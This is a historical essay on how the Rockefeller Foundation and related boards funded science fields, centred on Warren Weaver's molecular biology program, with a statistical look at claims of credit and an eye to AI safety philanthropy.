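# Rockefeller, Ford and Sloan as precedents for founding research centers and fields, and what they imply for AI safety philanthropy

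## How foundations build research fields, and Rockefeller practice before 1932

A private foundation uses a donor's capital to make grants for purposes its board chooses. Since the early twentieth century, several American foundations have used such grants to try to create new fields of research. The Rockefeller Foundation funded work applying physics and chemistry to biology from the 1930s. The Ford Foundation funded the study of foreign regions and the behavioral sciences after the Second World War, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported cognitive science from the 1970s. These funders could pay for salaries, buildings, training and meetings, but they could not supply the ideas or oblige universities to continue the work after the grants ended. Historians of philanthropy have long asked how far such money can create a field and how much credit the funder can claim for the field's later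 success.

These histories have gained a new audience among funders of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of that work, began studying earlier fields while deciding how to help a very young one. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety research as the organization saw it in mid-2016. Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists other studies it funded, on subjects such as the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs and conservative giving to universities. Muehlhauser's main finding is encouraging but rather imprecise: funders have already tried most of the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, centers), and the methods "often work". The finding deserves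 some caution because he also chose cases for the quality of the available sources, and historians seldom write about fields that fail early.

### Trustees and officers

A foundation's trustees make up its board, set its policy and approve its large grants. The officers are the paid staff: a president, the heads of divisions and, in present usage, program officers, who find and evaluate possible grantees and recommend grants. The trustees have formal authority, but they see mostly what the officers bring them, and an officer who has the donor's confidence can run a program almost alone.

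In *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (1978), the historian Robert Kohler drew on the correspondence of the Rockefeller boards of the 1920s and found both strong and weak officers. Wickliffe Rose, a former philosophy professor who had led the campaign against hookworm in the American South, took over one board in 1923 with almost full discretion and persuaded the Rockefellers to create another. Beardsley Ruml turned the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, a charity for the welfare of women and children, towards research in the social sciences. Edwin Embree was less successful. He proposed a program in "human biology" that ranged from heredity to mental hygiene, and the trustees let him explore it but never committed large sums. Simon Flexner, one of his critics, complained that he could not fit the parts together.

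Grantmaking may also be active, where the funder decides what work should exist and looks for people to do it, or responsive, where the funder chooses among proposals that others bring. Most programs mix the two, but the balance affects how much credit the funder deserves for the resulting work. A good unsolicited proposal might have found money elsewhere. An officer who seeks out researchers may start work that nobody had planned, at the risk that they will join for the money and leave when it ends.

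### What the money buys

A fellowship pays a person, usually a young one, to train or do research for a year or two, often away from home. Each award commits little money, and a cautious funder can leave the selection to others. In 1919 the Rockefeller Foundation's trustees felt that neither they nor their officers knew enough science to assess research proposals. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research*, they therefore paid the National Research Council to select fellows. The council's board included professors, people from industry and government representatives. It began with six fellowships in physics and seven in chemistry, and thirty years later the total had passed a thousand.

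A project grant pays for a specific piece of research over a limited time. Such grants later became the ordinary way to finance university science, but the early Rockefeller leaders distrusted them. Kohler reports that Jerome Greene rejected the idea in 1913 because he feared that the foundation would have too little influence over the individual scientists. In 1916 the foundation's leaders refused a request for a modest $50,000 to distribute in individual research grants.

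Buildings and endowments tie up more money for longer. An endowment is capital given to an institution so that it can spend the investment income. After 1928, the Rockefeller Foundation's capital of some $225 million brought in about $8 million a year. At that rate, a university needs about $28 of endowment for every dollar it wants to spend annually. An endowed laboratory need not come back for renewal, so the funder can end its support, but it also gives up any say in what the laboratory does next.

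A center is a research unit with its own director and budget, either inside a university or independent of one. It generally needs several of these tools at once. Yale's Institute of Human Relations is an early example. On the day workers broke ground for its building, the Harvard Crimson's *Angell Announces Gift for Yale Construction* (1929) reported that $2 million was available for the institute, all from two Rockefeller boards.

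Conferences and committees cost much less. The Social Science Research Council, which Ruml helped establish in 1923, employed no researchers. Its staff brought scholars together in committees that drew up research agendas, and it distributed foundation money as fellowships and grants. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, one such committee, on international relations, started in 1931 with $31,250 for two and a half years.

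### Centers, fields and the problem of credit

A field is a group of researchers who share problems, training, journals and jobs. It becomes a discipline when universities give it its own departments, degrees and permanent posts. A center can exist without a field around it, and many fields have prospered without becoming disciplines.

Bioethics, the longest of Muehlhauser's cases, shows the difference. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. At that point the subject had little besides these two centers. The Hastings Center then launched what became the leading journal, and early members of the Kennedy Institute wrote a textbook that medical schools across the country adopted. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics.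 By 1984, 84 percent required one in medical ethics or bioethics.

How much of that the grants caused depends on what would have happened without them, which no one can observe. Historians infer it from what other funding was available, what people were already planning, and what happened where conditions differed. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that the American Medical Association had for decades left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience, so courts and legislators looked for other experts. European medical societies kept their authority over the subject, and bioethicists there remained second-rank figures. If Baker is right, the same centers in London or Amsterdam would have achieved far less. Muehlhauser concludes that the funders did the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much came of them.

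### Three boards and $43.8 million

Rockefeller money reached the natural sciences through three legally separate boards with overlapping staff. The General Education Board, founded in 1902, could give only inside the United States. The Rockefeller Foundation, founded in 1913, spent its first years largely on public health and medicine. The International Education Board, which Rose designed and John D. Rockefeller Jr. financed with nearly $28 million, opened in 1923 and could work in any country. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who became the foundation's director for the natural sciences in 1932, later added up what the three had given before he took the post. His totals appear in an essay in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958*.

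| Board | Natural science appropriations before 1932 | Some of the main uses |
|---|---|---|
| General Education Board (1924–1929) | $12,158,500 | Science at American universities |
| Rockefeller Foundation (1913–1932) | $15,606,800 | Laboratories, fellowships, premedical science in China |
| International Education Board (from 1923) | $16,050,059 | A telescope, laboratories, agriculture, fellowships |
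| Total | $43,815,359 | |

Nearly 40 percent of the total was broad support, often for buildings or general endowment. Where the boards specified a field, the physical sciences received nearly four times as much as biology. About 70 percent of the money stayed in the United States. Weaver warned that the totals leave out medicine, to which the General Education Board alone gave nearly $100 million, and some of that money supported laboratory sciences close to biology. The ratio therefore overstates how much the boards neglected the life sciences.

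Three gifts made up roughly two-thirds of what the International Education Board spent on natural science and agriculture: $6 million to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) for a telescope, nearly $3 million to Cambridge University towards laboratories of agriculture, botany, physiology and zoology, and $2 million to Harvard for a biology building. The General Education Board, which worked within the United States, made gifts on a similar scale. It gave $2.5 million each to Caltech and the University of Chicago and $2 million to Princeton, largely to strengthen physics.

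The telescope alone took almost a seventh of the combined total. In 1928 the astronomer George Ellery Hale approached the International Education Board with a plan for a 200-inch mirror, twice the width of the one on Mount Wilson. The board approved it that autumn with remarkably little discussion, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Building the Hale Telescope*, although nobody had ever cast a mirror of that size. Hale first tried fused quartz, which cost more than $600,000 and failed. The Corning Glass Works cast the mirror in Pyrex in 1934, but the war stopped the polishing, and the mirror was not ready until 1947. Palomar Observatory's *The Rockefeller Foundation Grant* puts the Rockefeller boards' eventual spending at $6.6 million, in three grants.

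The slow progress of the work shows that an appropriation, the sum a board formally commits, may take years to be paid. A record of the pledge in the International Education Board's files lists allocations of $1,655,000 up to March 1931, of which Caltech had received about $1.39 million. The other $4,345,000 had not yet been allocated. Weaver's table counts appropriations, so about a tenth of its "pre-1932" money was still unallocated in March 1931.

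The telescope was an odd purchase for building a field, because astronomy already had observatories, journals and students, and Hale wanted a better instrument for them. There is still a fairly strong case that the telescope would not have been built without the grant, since few other patrons could have given $6 million for one machine. Most of Rose's other grants were smaller, and it is harder to judge how much credit they deserve for what followed.

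### Wickliffe Rose and the higher peaks

Rose's policy was to "make the peaks higher" by helping the strongest people and departments and leaving the weaker ones to others. He gave his grantees buildings, equipment and general research funds, but never money for a particular investigation. The eminent scientist at the head of the institute would decide what to study. Rose also wanted his board to be temporary. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The International Education Board, 1923-1938* quotes a founding plan in which he described the board as a "bird of passage" that would run no institutions of its own.

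In 1923 Rose began a five-month tour of European laboratories to find out who deserved support. The way he and his staff then chose is best documented in mathematics. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy advised Rose on promising people, and the American George David Birkhoff toured the continent for the board in 1926 and reported back at length. The staff drew maps of Europe's mathematical centers, with a color for each branch of the subject. On one day in December 1926, the board granted money for two new institutes, the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris and the Mathematical Institute at Göttingen (Schappacher 2022, *Philanthropic Capital for Mathematics*). Both would stand close to other science buildings. The board was paying for places where visitors would meet one another, and a good library was not enough. Two years earlier it had refused Gösta Mittag-Leffler, who wanted to secure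 the institute he had created around his own library outside Stockholm, apparently because the place was too isolated.

Fellowships supplied the visitors. Candidates needed proven excellence, a plan of study, sponsors, relative youth and the right languages. *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Mathematical Emigration between World Wars* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2015) adds that unpublished rules required an interview with an officer and a guaranteed job to return to, and forbade vacations. The program favored countries that its officers considered scientifically advanced, served Soviet mathematicians poorly and excluded Asian and African scholars. Of the 130 mathematicians who held fellowships from the board or, later, from the foundation, 33 eventually emigrated for good, 24 of them to the United States, many to escape the Nazis.

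In all, the board aided 57 institutions and 603 fellows, among them the physicists Enrico Fermi and Werner Heisenberg, who both went on to win Nobel prizes. Their success is weak evidence of what the money did, because Rose picked people who had already shown unusual ability, and a funder who backs proven talent will be associated with discoveries whether or not the grants made a difference. Niels Bohr, for example, was already renowned when he applied in 1923 for more space and equipment for his institute in Copenhagen. He received $40,000, and 25 of the board's fellows later studied under him. An abstract from the history of science congress iCHSTM (2013) describes the grant as small by Rockefeller standards but very timely, and lists other causes of Copenhagen's rise, including Denmark's neutrality in the war and a Danish state foundation's funding for Bohr's first foreign guests. The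 grant probably helped an already successful institute grow faster.

Rose's sharpest critic was Abraham Flexner, an education reformer who served under him at the General Education Board. Flexner argued that research belonged with teaching and that a separate division for science would divide what universities kept together. He conceded that fostering important individuals might be "tremendously effective in the long run", but said it was only one part of education. Flexner lost the argument, and his own programs declined.

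### The consolidation of 1928

By the mid-1920s the boards were interfering with each other's work. In the summer of 1926 Embree was at Cambridge to discuss biology while colleagues from the International Education Board were there to discuss medicine and the natural sciences, and Ruml had his own representative there for the social sciences. The boards' money also had less effect than before, because eight private universities now had endowments of between $20 million and $69 million each. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led the reorganization, wrote in 1927 that the boards' funds could scarcely affect higher education "on a quantitative basis". He thought they could still affect its quality, and that this was a reason to fund research.

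Kohler shows that the new policy came about haphazardly. Fosdick tried for months, without success, to divide the work by level of education. In October 1927 he met Embree, Ruml and a third officer, all by then out of favor, and heard a plan to divide it by function instead, with one board for the advancement of knowledge. Within weeks he had a similar plan of his own. Nobody surveyed what universities needed or what other patrons intended. Kohler thinks a more skilful head of medical education might have turned the whole foundation into a patron of medical research.

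In 1928 the trustees adopted a scheme under which the Rockefeller Foundation took over the natural sciences from the two education boards and the social sciences from Ruml's Memorial. Research now took priority over teaching and practical application, and support was to go to individuals for agreed projects more than to institutions. Rose regarded this as interference with scientific genius, and he retired the same year. The trustees were uneasy too, because many small grants would require expert officers, and experience had made them wary of strong officers. At the same meeting, they told the staff both to avoid grandiose plans and to take the initiative in proposing lines of research.

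The new science division had about $2 million a year to fund physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics and every other science except medicine, anywhere in the world. Spread evenly, the money would have had no noticeable effect. In 1933, at Weaver's urging, the trustees agreed to choose a field first and then the leading people within it, and they chose biology.

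## Warren Weaver's biology program at the Rockefeller Foundation, 1932–1959

Weaver had never done an experiment in biology. He had taught mathematics at the University of Wisconsin for twelve years, and physicists knew him mainly for a textbook on electromagnetism that he wrote with his former teacher, Max Mason. Mason became president of the Rockefeller Foundation in 1930 and needed a director for the natural sciences. He invited Weaver to New York in the fall of 1931, according to *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987). Weaver told the trustees that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, but that he was not the man to run a program in it. They offered him the post anyway. He accepted partly because he thought he had risen as far as he could in mathematics. He later wrote that he could teach and organize but lacked the creative spark of a good researcher.

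Another director might well have chosen another field. The plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, who held the job for about a year before Weaver, wanted to support the basic sciences behind agriculture and forestry. Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, attributes the choice of field largely to chance and to Weaver's preferences. He also finds nothing new in the idea of applying physics and chemistry to living things, which reformers in genetics and embryology were already promoting. It was unusual, however, for a foundation officer to plan to organize his whole budget around that idea.

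### Three kinds of problem

Weaver explained his reasoning most fully in his essay for the Rockefeller Foundation's 1958 report. It begins with what he called problems of simplicity, in which one quantity depends almost entirely on one other, as the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. Physicists of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries learned to solve such problems, and their results led to the telephone, the automobile and the airplane. Biologists could seldom work this way, because dozens of quantities change at once in a living thing and an experimenter can rarely hold all but two of them constant. Living things are also hard to study in parts. A watch spring behaves much the same outside the watch, but biologists can soon learn little more from a heart once it is cut out of an animal.

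After 1900, physicists turned from systems with very few parts to systems with millions. Weaver illustrated the change with a billiard table. Nineteenth-century mechanics can predict the path of one ball. The calculation is too laborious for ten or fifteen balls, but becomes manageable again for millions if they move at random. Nobody can then follow a particular ball, but physicists can use statistics to calculate the average number of balls that hit a stretch of rail each second, or the average distance a ball travels between collisions. An insurance company uses the same method to predict how many of its customers will die in a year without knowing which ones. Weaver called problems of this kind "problems of disorganized complexity." The method fails if someone lines the balls up and starts them all along parallel paths, because their movements are then no longer random.

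Problems of organized complexity lie between the two. They involve a moderate number of quantities, but the number matters less than how the quantities depend on one another, which an average would hide. Weaver's examples include why a salamander can regrow a leg and a human cannot, and why a substance may be poisonous when its mirror image is harmless. He also included the price of wheat and the behavior of a labor union.

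Weaver's case for biology followed from this scheme. Scientists already had good methods for simple and disorganized problems, so he expected physics to keep advancing without extra money. Biology was further behind, but many organized problems contain smaller parts that researchers can separate and measure, and physicists and chemists had built instruments for doing so. About $2 million a year would therefore achieve the most by bringing those instruments, and the people who understood them, into biology.

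This is a sensible argument about where extra money makes a difference, but it does not single out biology, since by Weaver's own account economics also deals in organized complexity. The argument also favors the parts of biology that resemble chemistry, and Weaver admitted to being overenthusiastic about work that can be measured precisely. He adapted the passage on complexity from a chapter he published in 1947, so the trustees of 1933 may not have heard the argument in this form.

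The trustees heard a more emotional argument. In the depths of the Depression, some people blamed physics and engineering for unemployment and called for a moratorium on research. A memorandum for the trustees argued that people had learned to control inanimate forces faster than living ones. In a report of February 1934, which Kohler quotes at length, Weaver asked whether science could breed "superior men", bring sex under rational control and make human behavior more reasonable. He called the goal "a new science of Man". Little of this concerned the structure of molecules, which became the program's main interest only after several years of budget cuts and changes in the division of work.

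### The rule of 1933 and its critics

Weaver's first plan, in the autumn of 1932, included the physics of the earth and atmosphere, quantitative psychology, the structure of matter and the theory of probability. Mason removed most of this, and the trustees dropped the remaining earth science in 1934. What was left was a program in "vital processes", with a statement of principles that reversed Wickliffe Rose's practice of choosing leaders before fields. According to the statement, earlier selection had "consisted chiefly of a choice of scientific leaders", but the officers would now let "interest in the fields play the dominant role".

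The statement also set aside a small reserve for "unpredictable but unquestionable opportunities". Proposals had to be exceptionally good and so unusual that they would set no precedent. These exceptions took about 4 percent of the money between 1932 and 1959. They included two further grants to finish the Palomar telescope, a mechanical computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a large cyclotron, a particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence built in California. Weaver also used exceptional grants to strengthen applied mathematics before the war, and he thought they had helped. He considered his grants in meteorology much less successful, because he never persuaded the trustees to make the subject even a minor program.

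The rule faced a serious challenge within two years. The return on the foundation's securities fell from 6.59 percent of book value in 1929 to 4.21 percent in 1933, and one trustee wanted to put a large share of the available money into studying crime. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee behind the 1928 reorganization, led a review of the whole foundation and asked several scientists about Weaver's plans. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, was the most hostile. He thought a favored field would attract scientists who cared more about grants than about the problem. He also found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate the funding of biology, and denied that a set of laboratory methods amounted to a program.

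David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School and a trustee, was friendlier but also doubtful. He expected a slow accumulation of knowledge that might become profoundly important "in the course of a few decades", and he saw no sign that large sums would bring quick results. His forecast was good, since it was nineteen years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, the material genes are made of.

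Fosdick kept the program. In his report, he conceded much of Flexner's point about incentives, acknowledging that plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for any subject in which a foundation announced an interest. In response, he asked the officers for tact and stricter selection. To save money, he also ended the grants that universities could distribute as they liked, which, as Kohler points out, left the officers with more control over research than before.

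### How the officers worked

The program usually gave project grants of about $6,700 a year for three years. A typical grant paid for researchers, often from different departments, to apply a physical or chemical technique to a biological problem, while the university covered overhead. Weaver had hoped to rely on larger grants to institutions, which need fewer expert staff to administer, but the financial crisis of 1933–34 ruled those out. The project grants turned out to suit him very well because they were small enough not to alarm the trustees and specific enough for a foundation officer to influence the plan. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 31 of them in the United States. Sixteen of the 39 were in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in endocrinology and nutrition, and six in genetics.

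To choose well, the officers had to know many scientists. Weaver at first relied on committees of the National Research Council, but as he gained confidence he sought out people himself. His official diary for 1935 and 1936 records interviews, laboratory tours, and the itinerary of a European trip that lasted most of May 1935. Two officers in Paris, Wilbur Tisdale and Harry Miller, covered the continent. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the staff also looked for researchers whose work already crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems.

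Weaver weighed each subject's promise against the money it could get elsewhere. Nutrition mattered a great deal to the public, but government agencies and drug companies already paid for it, so he limited his support there to vitamin chemistry. Experimental embryology seemed to him small, healthy and not yet ready for the new techniques. Biophysics needed help most. He called it "an orphan subject" in 1938, because able young physicists would not commit to a profession with so few permanent jobs. To change that, the foundation would have had to endow chairs, build laboratories and recruit students for years, which it was unwilling to do.

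Weaver therefore concentrated on biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which already had departments, students and a record of success. Encouraging a new kind of research within these disciplines was cheaper than founding a new one, and he could do it without backing their established leaders. Kohler found few conventional biochemists among the recipients of project grants in biochemistry and biophysics. The older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent, and most of the money went to chemists, physicists, physiologists and other outsiders.

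Alongside its project grants, the foundation funded fellowships. About 1,400 people held them in the natural sciences and agriculture between 1932 and the late 1950s, and most trained outside their own countries. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Rheinberger 2012) explains that scientists had to travel to learn to use the new instruments, because in the 1930s only a handful of laboratories had them and only the people who worked there knew how to use them. After the Nazis took power, the foundation also helped many refugee scientists settle abroad.

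One fellow was Max Delbrück, a physicist from Berlin who moved to Caltech and took up genetics. Thirty years later he wrote to Weaver that he could hardly have made his contributions to biology without the foundation's encouragement in 1937 and its later support. Rees finds this persuasive. Delbrück may have overstated his debt out of courtesy to a former patron, but he did change both country and subject, and few other funders at the time would have paid for that.

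### Linus Pauling and the hemoglobin problem

The foundation was supporting the chemist Linus Pauling at Caltech before Weaver arrived. In 1930 Mason had made a grant for Pauling's work using X-rays to find out how atoms are arranged in crystals. From 1932 to 1935 the foundation gave Caltech $10,000 a year for his research, which dealt mainly with fairly simple molecules.

On November 23, 1934, Weaver told Pauling to expect one more year of funding at that rate, for problems of biological significance (Weaver, 1934, *Letter from Warren Weaver to Linus Pauling*). Pauling asked for three years. He proposed to study the structures of chlorophyll and hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and warned that one year would probably be too short even for a real test of his methods on hemoglobin. Caltech promised a further $5,000 a year. By the end of December, the foundation's executive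 committee had approved up to $10,000 a year for three years from July 1935. In January 1935, Pauling reported that experiments on hemoglobin had begun, although he was having trouble finding pure substances (Pauling, 1935, *Letter from Linus Pauling to Warren Weaver*).

It had taken about five weeks to turn Pauling, a crystallographer, towards research on proteins, or at least to commit him to it. He described his earlier work as preparation for biochemical problems, but he was applying to a funder that wanted biology, so it is hard to know how far he would have gone in that direction anyway. His support from 1932 to 1938 cost at most $60,000, or one percent of what the International Education Board had pledged for the telescope.

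The funding took years to produce an important result. In August 1944, Pauling proposed a much larger project on proteins for after the war (*Letter from Linus Pauling to Warren Weaver*, 1944). He wrote that Caltech had the equipment but needed perhaps twenty more full-time assistants to analyze the diffraction patterns from which chemists infer a structure. Pauling and his colleague Robert Corey later used years of measurements of amino acids, the small units from which proteins are built, to propose the alpha helix, a coil that occurs in many proteins. This was an important result of the funding, but not the one in the 1934 application. Hemoglobin took longer. When Weaver wrote his essay in 1958, Max Perutz at Cambridge had obtained a confusing two-dimensional picture of it, and no one had determined the complete structure of any protein.

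### Copenhagen, Uppsala and a bread mold

Niels Bohr received Rockefeller money under both policies. A decade after the general grant for his institute, the foundation funded him, the chemist George von Hevesy and the physiologist August Krogh specifically to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. A radioactive atom behaves chemically almost like an ordinary one but gives off radiation, so experimenters can put such atoms into a substance, give it to an animal and use a counter to trace where in the body they go. Between 1937 and 1939 the foundation helped Copenhagen and six other places install cyclotrons or other machines for producing isotopes. After the war the US Atomic Energy Commission became the main supplier, and biologists no longer needed their own machines.

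The Svedberg, at Uppsala in Sweden, received a grant to develop the ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. The machine spins a liquid at up to a thousand turns a second, which separates particles of different densities and helps chemists estimate the weight of a protein molecule. In 1936 only two high-speed analytical models existed, Svedberg's own and a copy in London. The foundation paid the University of Wisconsin to build a third, and the next year it helped Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia design an electric drive. By 1958 manufacturers were selling versions that nonspecialists could operate.

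The officers sometimes underestimated how useful such machines would become. When they began to fund electron microscopes in 1941, they supposed that one would be enough for a whole university. Within two decades a single department often had two or more.

At Stanford in the early 1940s, George Beadle and Edward Tatum depended much less on new apparatus. The foundation had already supported Beadle's work with Boris Ephrussi on the inheritance of eye color. Beadle and Tatum turned to a red bread mold, *Neurospora*, which normally makes most of the chemicals it needs. They exposed the mold to X-rays, which damage genes at random, and looked for strains that could no longer grow on the usual simple food. If adding thiamine, a B vitamin, allowed one of these strains to grow again, the strain had probably lost an enzyme (a protein that carries out one chemical step) needed to make thiamine. If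 the strain passed on the defect as a single gene, that gene presumably controlled the enzyme. By repeating the procedure for many chemicals, they linked genes to specific chemical reactions.

In a 1936 progress report to the foundation, when the program was only three years old, Weaver conceded that a considerable part of its support had increased the quantity of research without changing its character. He thought the best evidence of a deeper influence was the work of a few people and groups, including Pauling and the Copenhagen team.

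### Where $88 million went

The trustees appropriated $88,348,093 for the natural sciences between January 1, 1932, and January 1, 1959, according to Weaver's accounts in the 1958 Rockefeller Foundation report. That is an average of about $3.3 million a year over 27 years.

| Use | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Research in universities and other laboratories | 62.5% | $55.2 million |
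| Field operations by the foundation's own staff | 16.4% | $14.5 million |
| Fellowships | 13.5% | $11.9 million |
| Endowment | 4.0% | $3.5 million |
| Buildings | 3.6% | $3.2 million |

Earlier practice was very different. According to Kohler, the International Education Board spent 1.6 percent of its natural science money directly on research, and the General Education Board 1.1 percent. Even between 1929 and 1932, after the trustees had adopted a policy of advancing knowledge, the foundation put two-thirds of its natural science spending into capital. Under Weaver, less than 8 percent went to buildings and endowment combined.

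These percentages cover more than biology, however. Weaver used "Experimental Biology Program" as a name for everything his division did, including agriculture and virus research. Biology in the narrower sense received $48,947,152, or about 55 percent. Agriculture received almost a third, although it was active for only 17 of the 27 years. The field operations in the table belong entirely to agriculture and virus research. Research accounts for about three-quarters of the spending outside field operations. In his autobiography, Weaver put the program's grants at roughly $90 million, but because that figure covers the whole division, it is far more than the sum spent on creating molecular biology.

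The $48.9 million was less specialized than the rule of 1933 suggests. Weaver classed nearly half of it, $23,435,326, as "basic support" and did not assign it to any branch of biology. Much of this presumably went to whole departments or large groups, such as those he describes at Caltech, Chicago, Johns Hopkins, MIT and Stanford. About $11.1 million went to the branches of biology proper and $10.7 million to work that joined biology with chemistry. Physics accounted for $3.3 million and mathematics for less than $500,000.

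"Molecular biology" is only one of eight headings within the $11.1 million. That heading understates the field's share, because Weaver counted biochemistry, structure studies and instruments elsewhere. He also warned that another person would have sorted many of the grants differently. Even so, the accounts show that the foundation supported biology broadly, with a strong preference for chemical and physical methods. Choosing leading people and institutions, as Rose had done, also remained important, and Caltech did well under both Rose's policy and Weaver's.

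### From "vital processes" to "molecular biology"

The program's name changed along with its contents. In 1934 the trustees urged Weaver to call it "experimental biology" instead of "vital processes", which confused people. In those years he worked closely with Alan Gregg, the head of medical sciences, on what they called "psychobiology", which ranged from hormones and sex research to psychiatry. The partnership gave Weaver some protection, since basic research looked more useful when it was associated with medicine.

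Fosdick, who became president of the foundation in 1936, separated Weaver's program from Gregg's in 1937. Gregg took hormones, nutrition and sex research. Weaver was relieved to lose them, and within a week of the trustees' approval he asked to include organic and physical chemistry in his program. The foundation's next annual report opened its section on natural science with sixteen pages headed "Molecular Biology". Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, regards Weaver as the first person to use the term for a broad research program.

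By then most of the grants described by the name were already under way, so it gave a common label to work in several disciplines. The Rockefeller Archive Center says that scientists adopted the name quickly, but Rheinberger dates its adoption to the decades after the Second World War, when more and more researchers used it to describe themselves. Researchers' use of the name for themselves is better evidence that a field existed than its use as a heading in a funder's report.

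### Federal money and the move to agriculture

Weaver spent most of the war on military research and had little time for the foundation. From July 1940 he led a government group that developed sights and aiming devices for guns and bombs. But when Howard Florey, an Oxford scientist, told him in London in 1941 that British industry could not spare the capacity to produce penicillin, Weaver arranged the money for Florey to visit American companies that might make it.

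After the war, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed services all funded research on a scale the foundation could not match, so it was no longer the obvious source of money for American biology. From about 1951 it reduced its project grants for biology in the United States.

The foundation ended its long support of about half a dozen groups, departments or universities with a large final grant to each. It also gave outstanding leaders flexible grants for five or seven years. The recipient could spend the money on anything in his research program, draw up to about one and a half times the yearly average in any one year, and keep whatever he did not use. A 1953 memorandum compared these grants to a little mortar between many bricks. For example, a professor might have to offer a young scientist a job months before a federal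 agency decided on the professor's next grant. With foundation money in reserve, he could make the offer at once, and if the federal grant arrived he could leave the reserve untouched.

The larger change was a move into agriculture, which the Rockefeller Archive Center credits to Weaver. He argued that the foundation could now apply biological knowledge to plant breeding and so to hunger. The agricultural work had begun a decade earlier, when the foundation sent a team to Mexico in 1941 to see whether it could help improve food crops. The resulting program cost $10,000 in its first year, $30,000 in its second, $20,000 in its third and nearly $200,000 in its fourth. It started with one foundation scientist and one Mexican associate. By 1958 it employed 18 foundation staff and about 104 Mexicans, and similar programs had opened in Colombia, Chile and India.

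In biology the officers had chosen among university scientists and paid them to pursue agreed projects, whereas in Mexico the foundation hired its own scientists, worked inside the ministry of agriculture and set practical goals, such as wheat that resisted disease. The foundation could claim more direct responsibility for the results in Mexico, but it also had to maintain a permanent staff.

These overlapping changes explain why accounts of the biology program end at different dates. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates its end to 1951, when the foundation was cutting back in the United States and agriculture was gaining importance. Weaver's accounts continue to the start of 1959, because he counted agriculture as part of the same program and was about to retire. The foundation did not completely withdraw from biology at either date. In 1958 it was still making grants for genetics at Lund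 and Pavia and for crystallography at Oxford. Weaver left in July 1959, when he reached the retirement age, and became vice-president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

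## Did Rockefeller money create molecular biology?

Weaver published the best-known evidence for his program in his autobiography, *Scene of Change* (1970), eleven years after he left the foundation. He reported a count by George Beadle, who had shared a Nobel prize in 1958 for the bread-mold experiments. Beadle had identified eighteen people who worked on some aspect of molecular biology and won Nobel prizes between 1954 and 1965. Fifteen of them had received help from the Rockefeller Foundation. Rees reports that Weaver thought the timing mattered more than the number, because the help had come on average more than nineteen years before the prize.

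Others have since repeated the count, among them Eric Gilliam, who writes the newsletter FreakTakes and calls the autobiography "ludicrously underrated". The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, goes further and credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". Weaver's own claims varied. In 1970 he called the foundation's support vital "in encouraging and accelerating and even in initiating" molecular biology, but in his 1958 essay he had described each grant as "an experiment without a control". He could not observe what Pauling, Delbrück and Beadle would have done in the 1930s without Rockefeller money.

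### What fifteen out of eighteen can show

The count means little unless we know how many comparable scientists the foundation supported who never won a prize. If it had supported some share of the plausible candidates with no idea which would win, each of the eighteen laureates would have had the same chance of support as any other candidate.

If the share was one half, the chance that fifteen or more of the eighteen had support is the same as the chance of getting fifteen or more heads in eighteen coin tosses. Of the 262,144 possible sequences, 988 have that many heads, so the chance is about 0.4 percent. For any other share s, the chance that exactly k of the eighteen had support is C(18, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(18 − k), where C(18, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from eighteen. Adding the results for k = 15, 16, 17 and 18 gives the last column below.

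| Share of plausible winners supported | Expected number among the eighteen | Chance of fifteen or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.0 | 0.4% |
| 60% | 10.8 | 3% |
| 70% | 12.6 | 16% |
| 80% | 14.4 | 50% |

If the foundation funded only half the candidates, its officers probably had some skill in choosing people, because luck is a poor explanation for Beadle's figure. If it funded 80 percent, the figure could have arisen without any skill on their part.

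Rees gives no estimate of the share, but it may well have been high. She notes that Weaver's $2 million a year was a large percentage of all the money available for research in the United States in 1932. Kohler considers private foundations the most significant patrons of American academic science before the Second World War. But Weaver had chosen only 39 projects by the end of 1934, so project grants alone cannot have reached most of the promising people in biology.

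Much therefore depends on what counts as support. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, Rockefeller grants paid for X-ray equipment and many of the assistants at the Cambridge laboratory where Watson and Crick worked. Counting everyone in such a laboratory as supported adds laureates, but also many colleagues who never won a prize. The same problem affects a larger tally, in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline*, of 47 Nobel laureates, mostly in medicine and chemistry, who had significant Rockefeller support before their prizes. That tally is good evidence of how many scientists the Rockefeller institutions reached, but much weaker evidence that they chose well.

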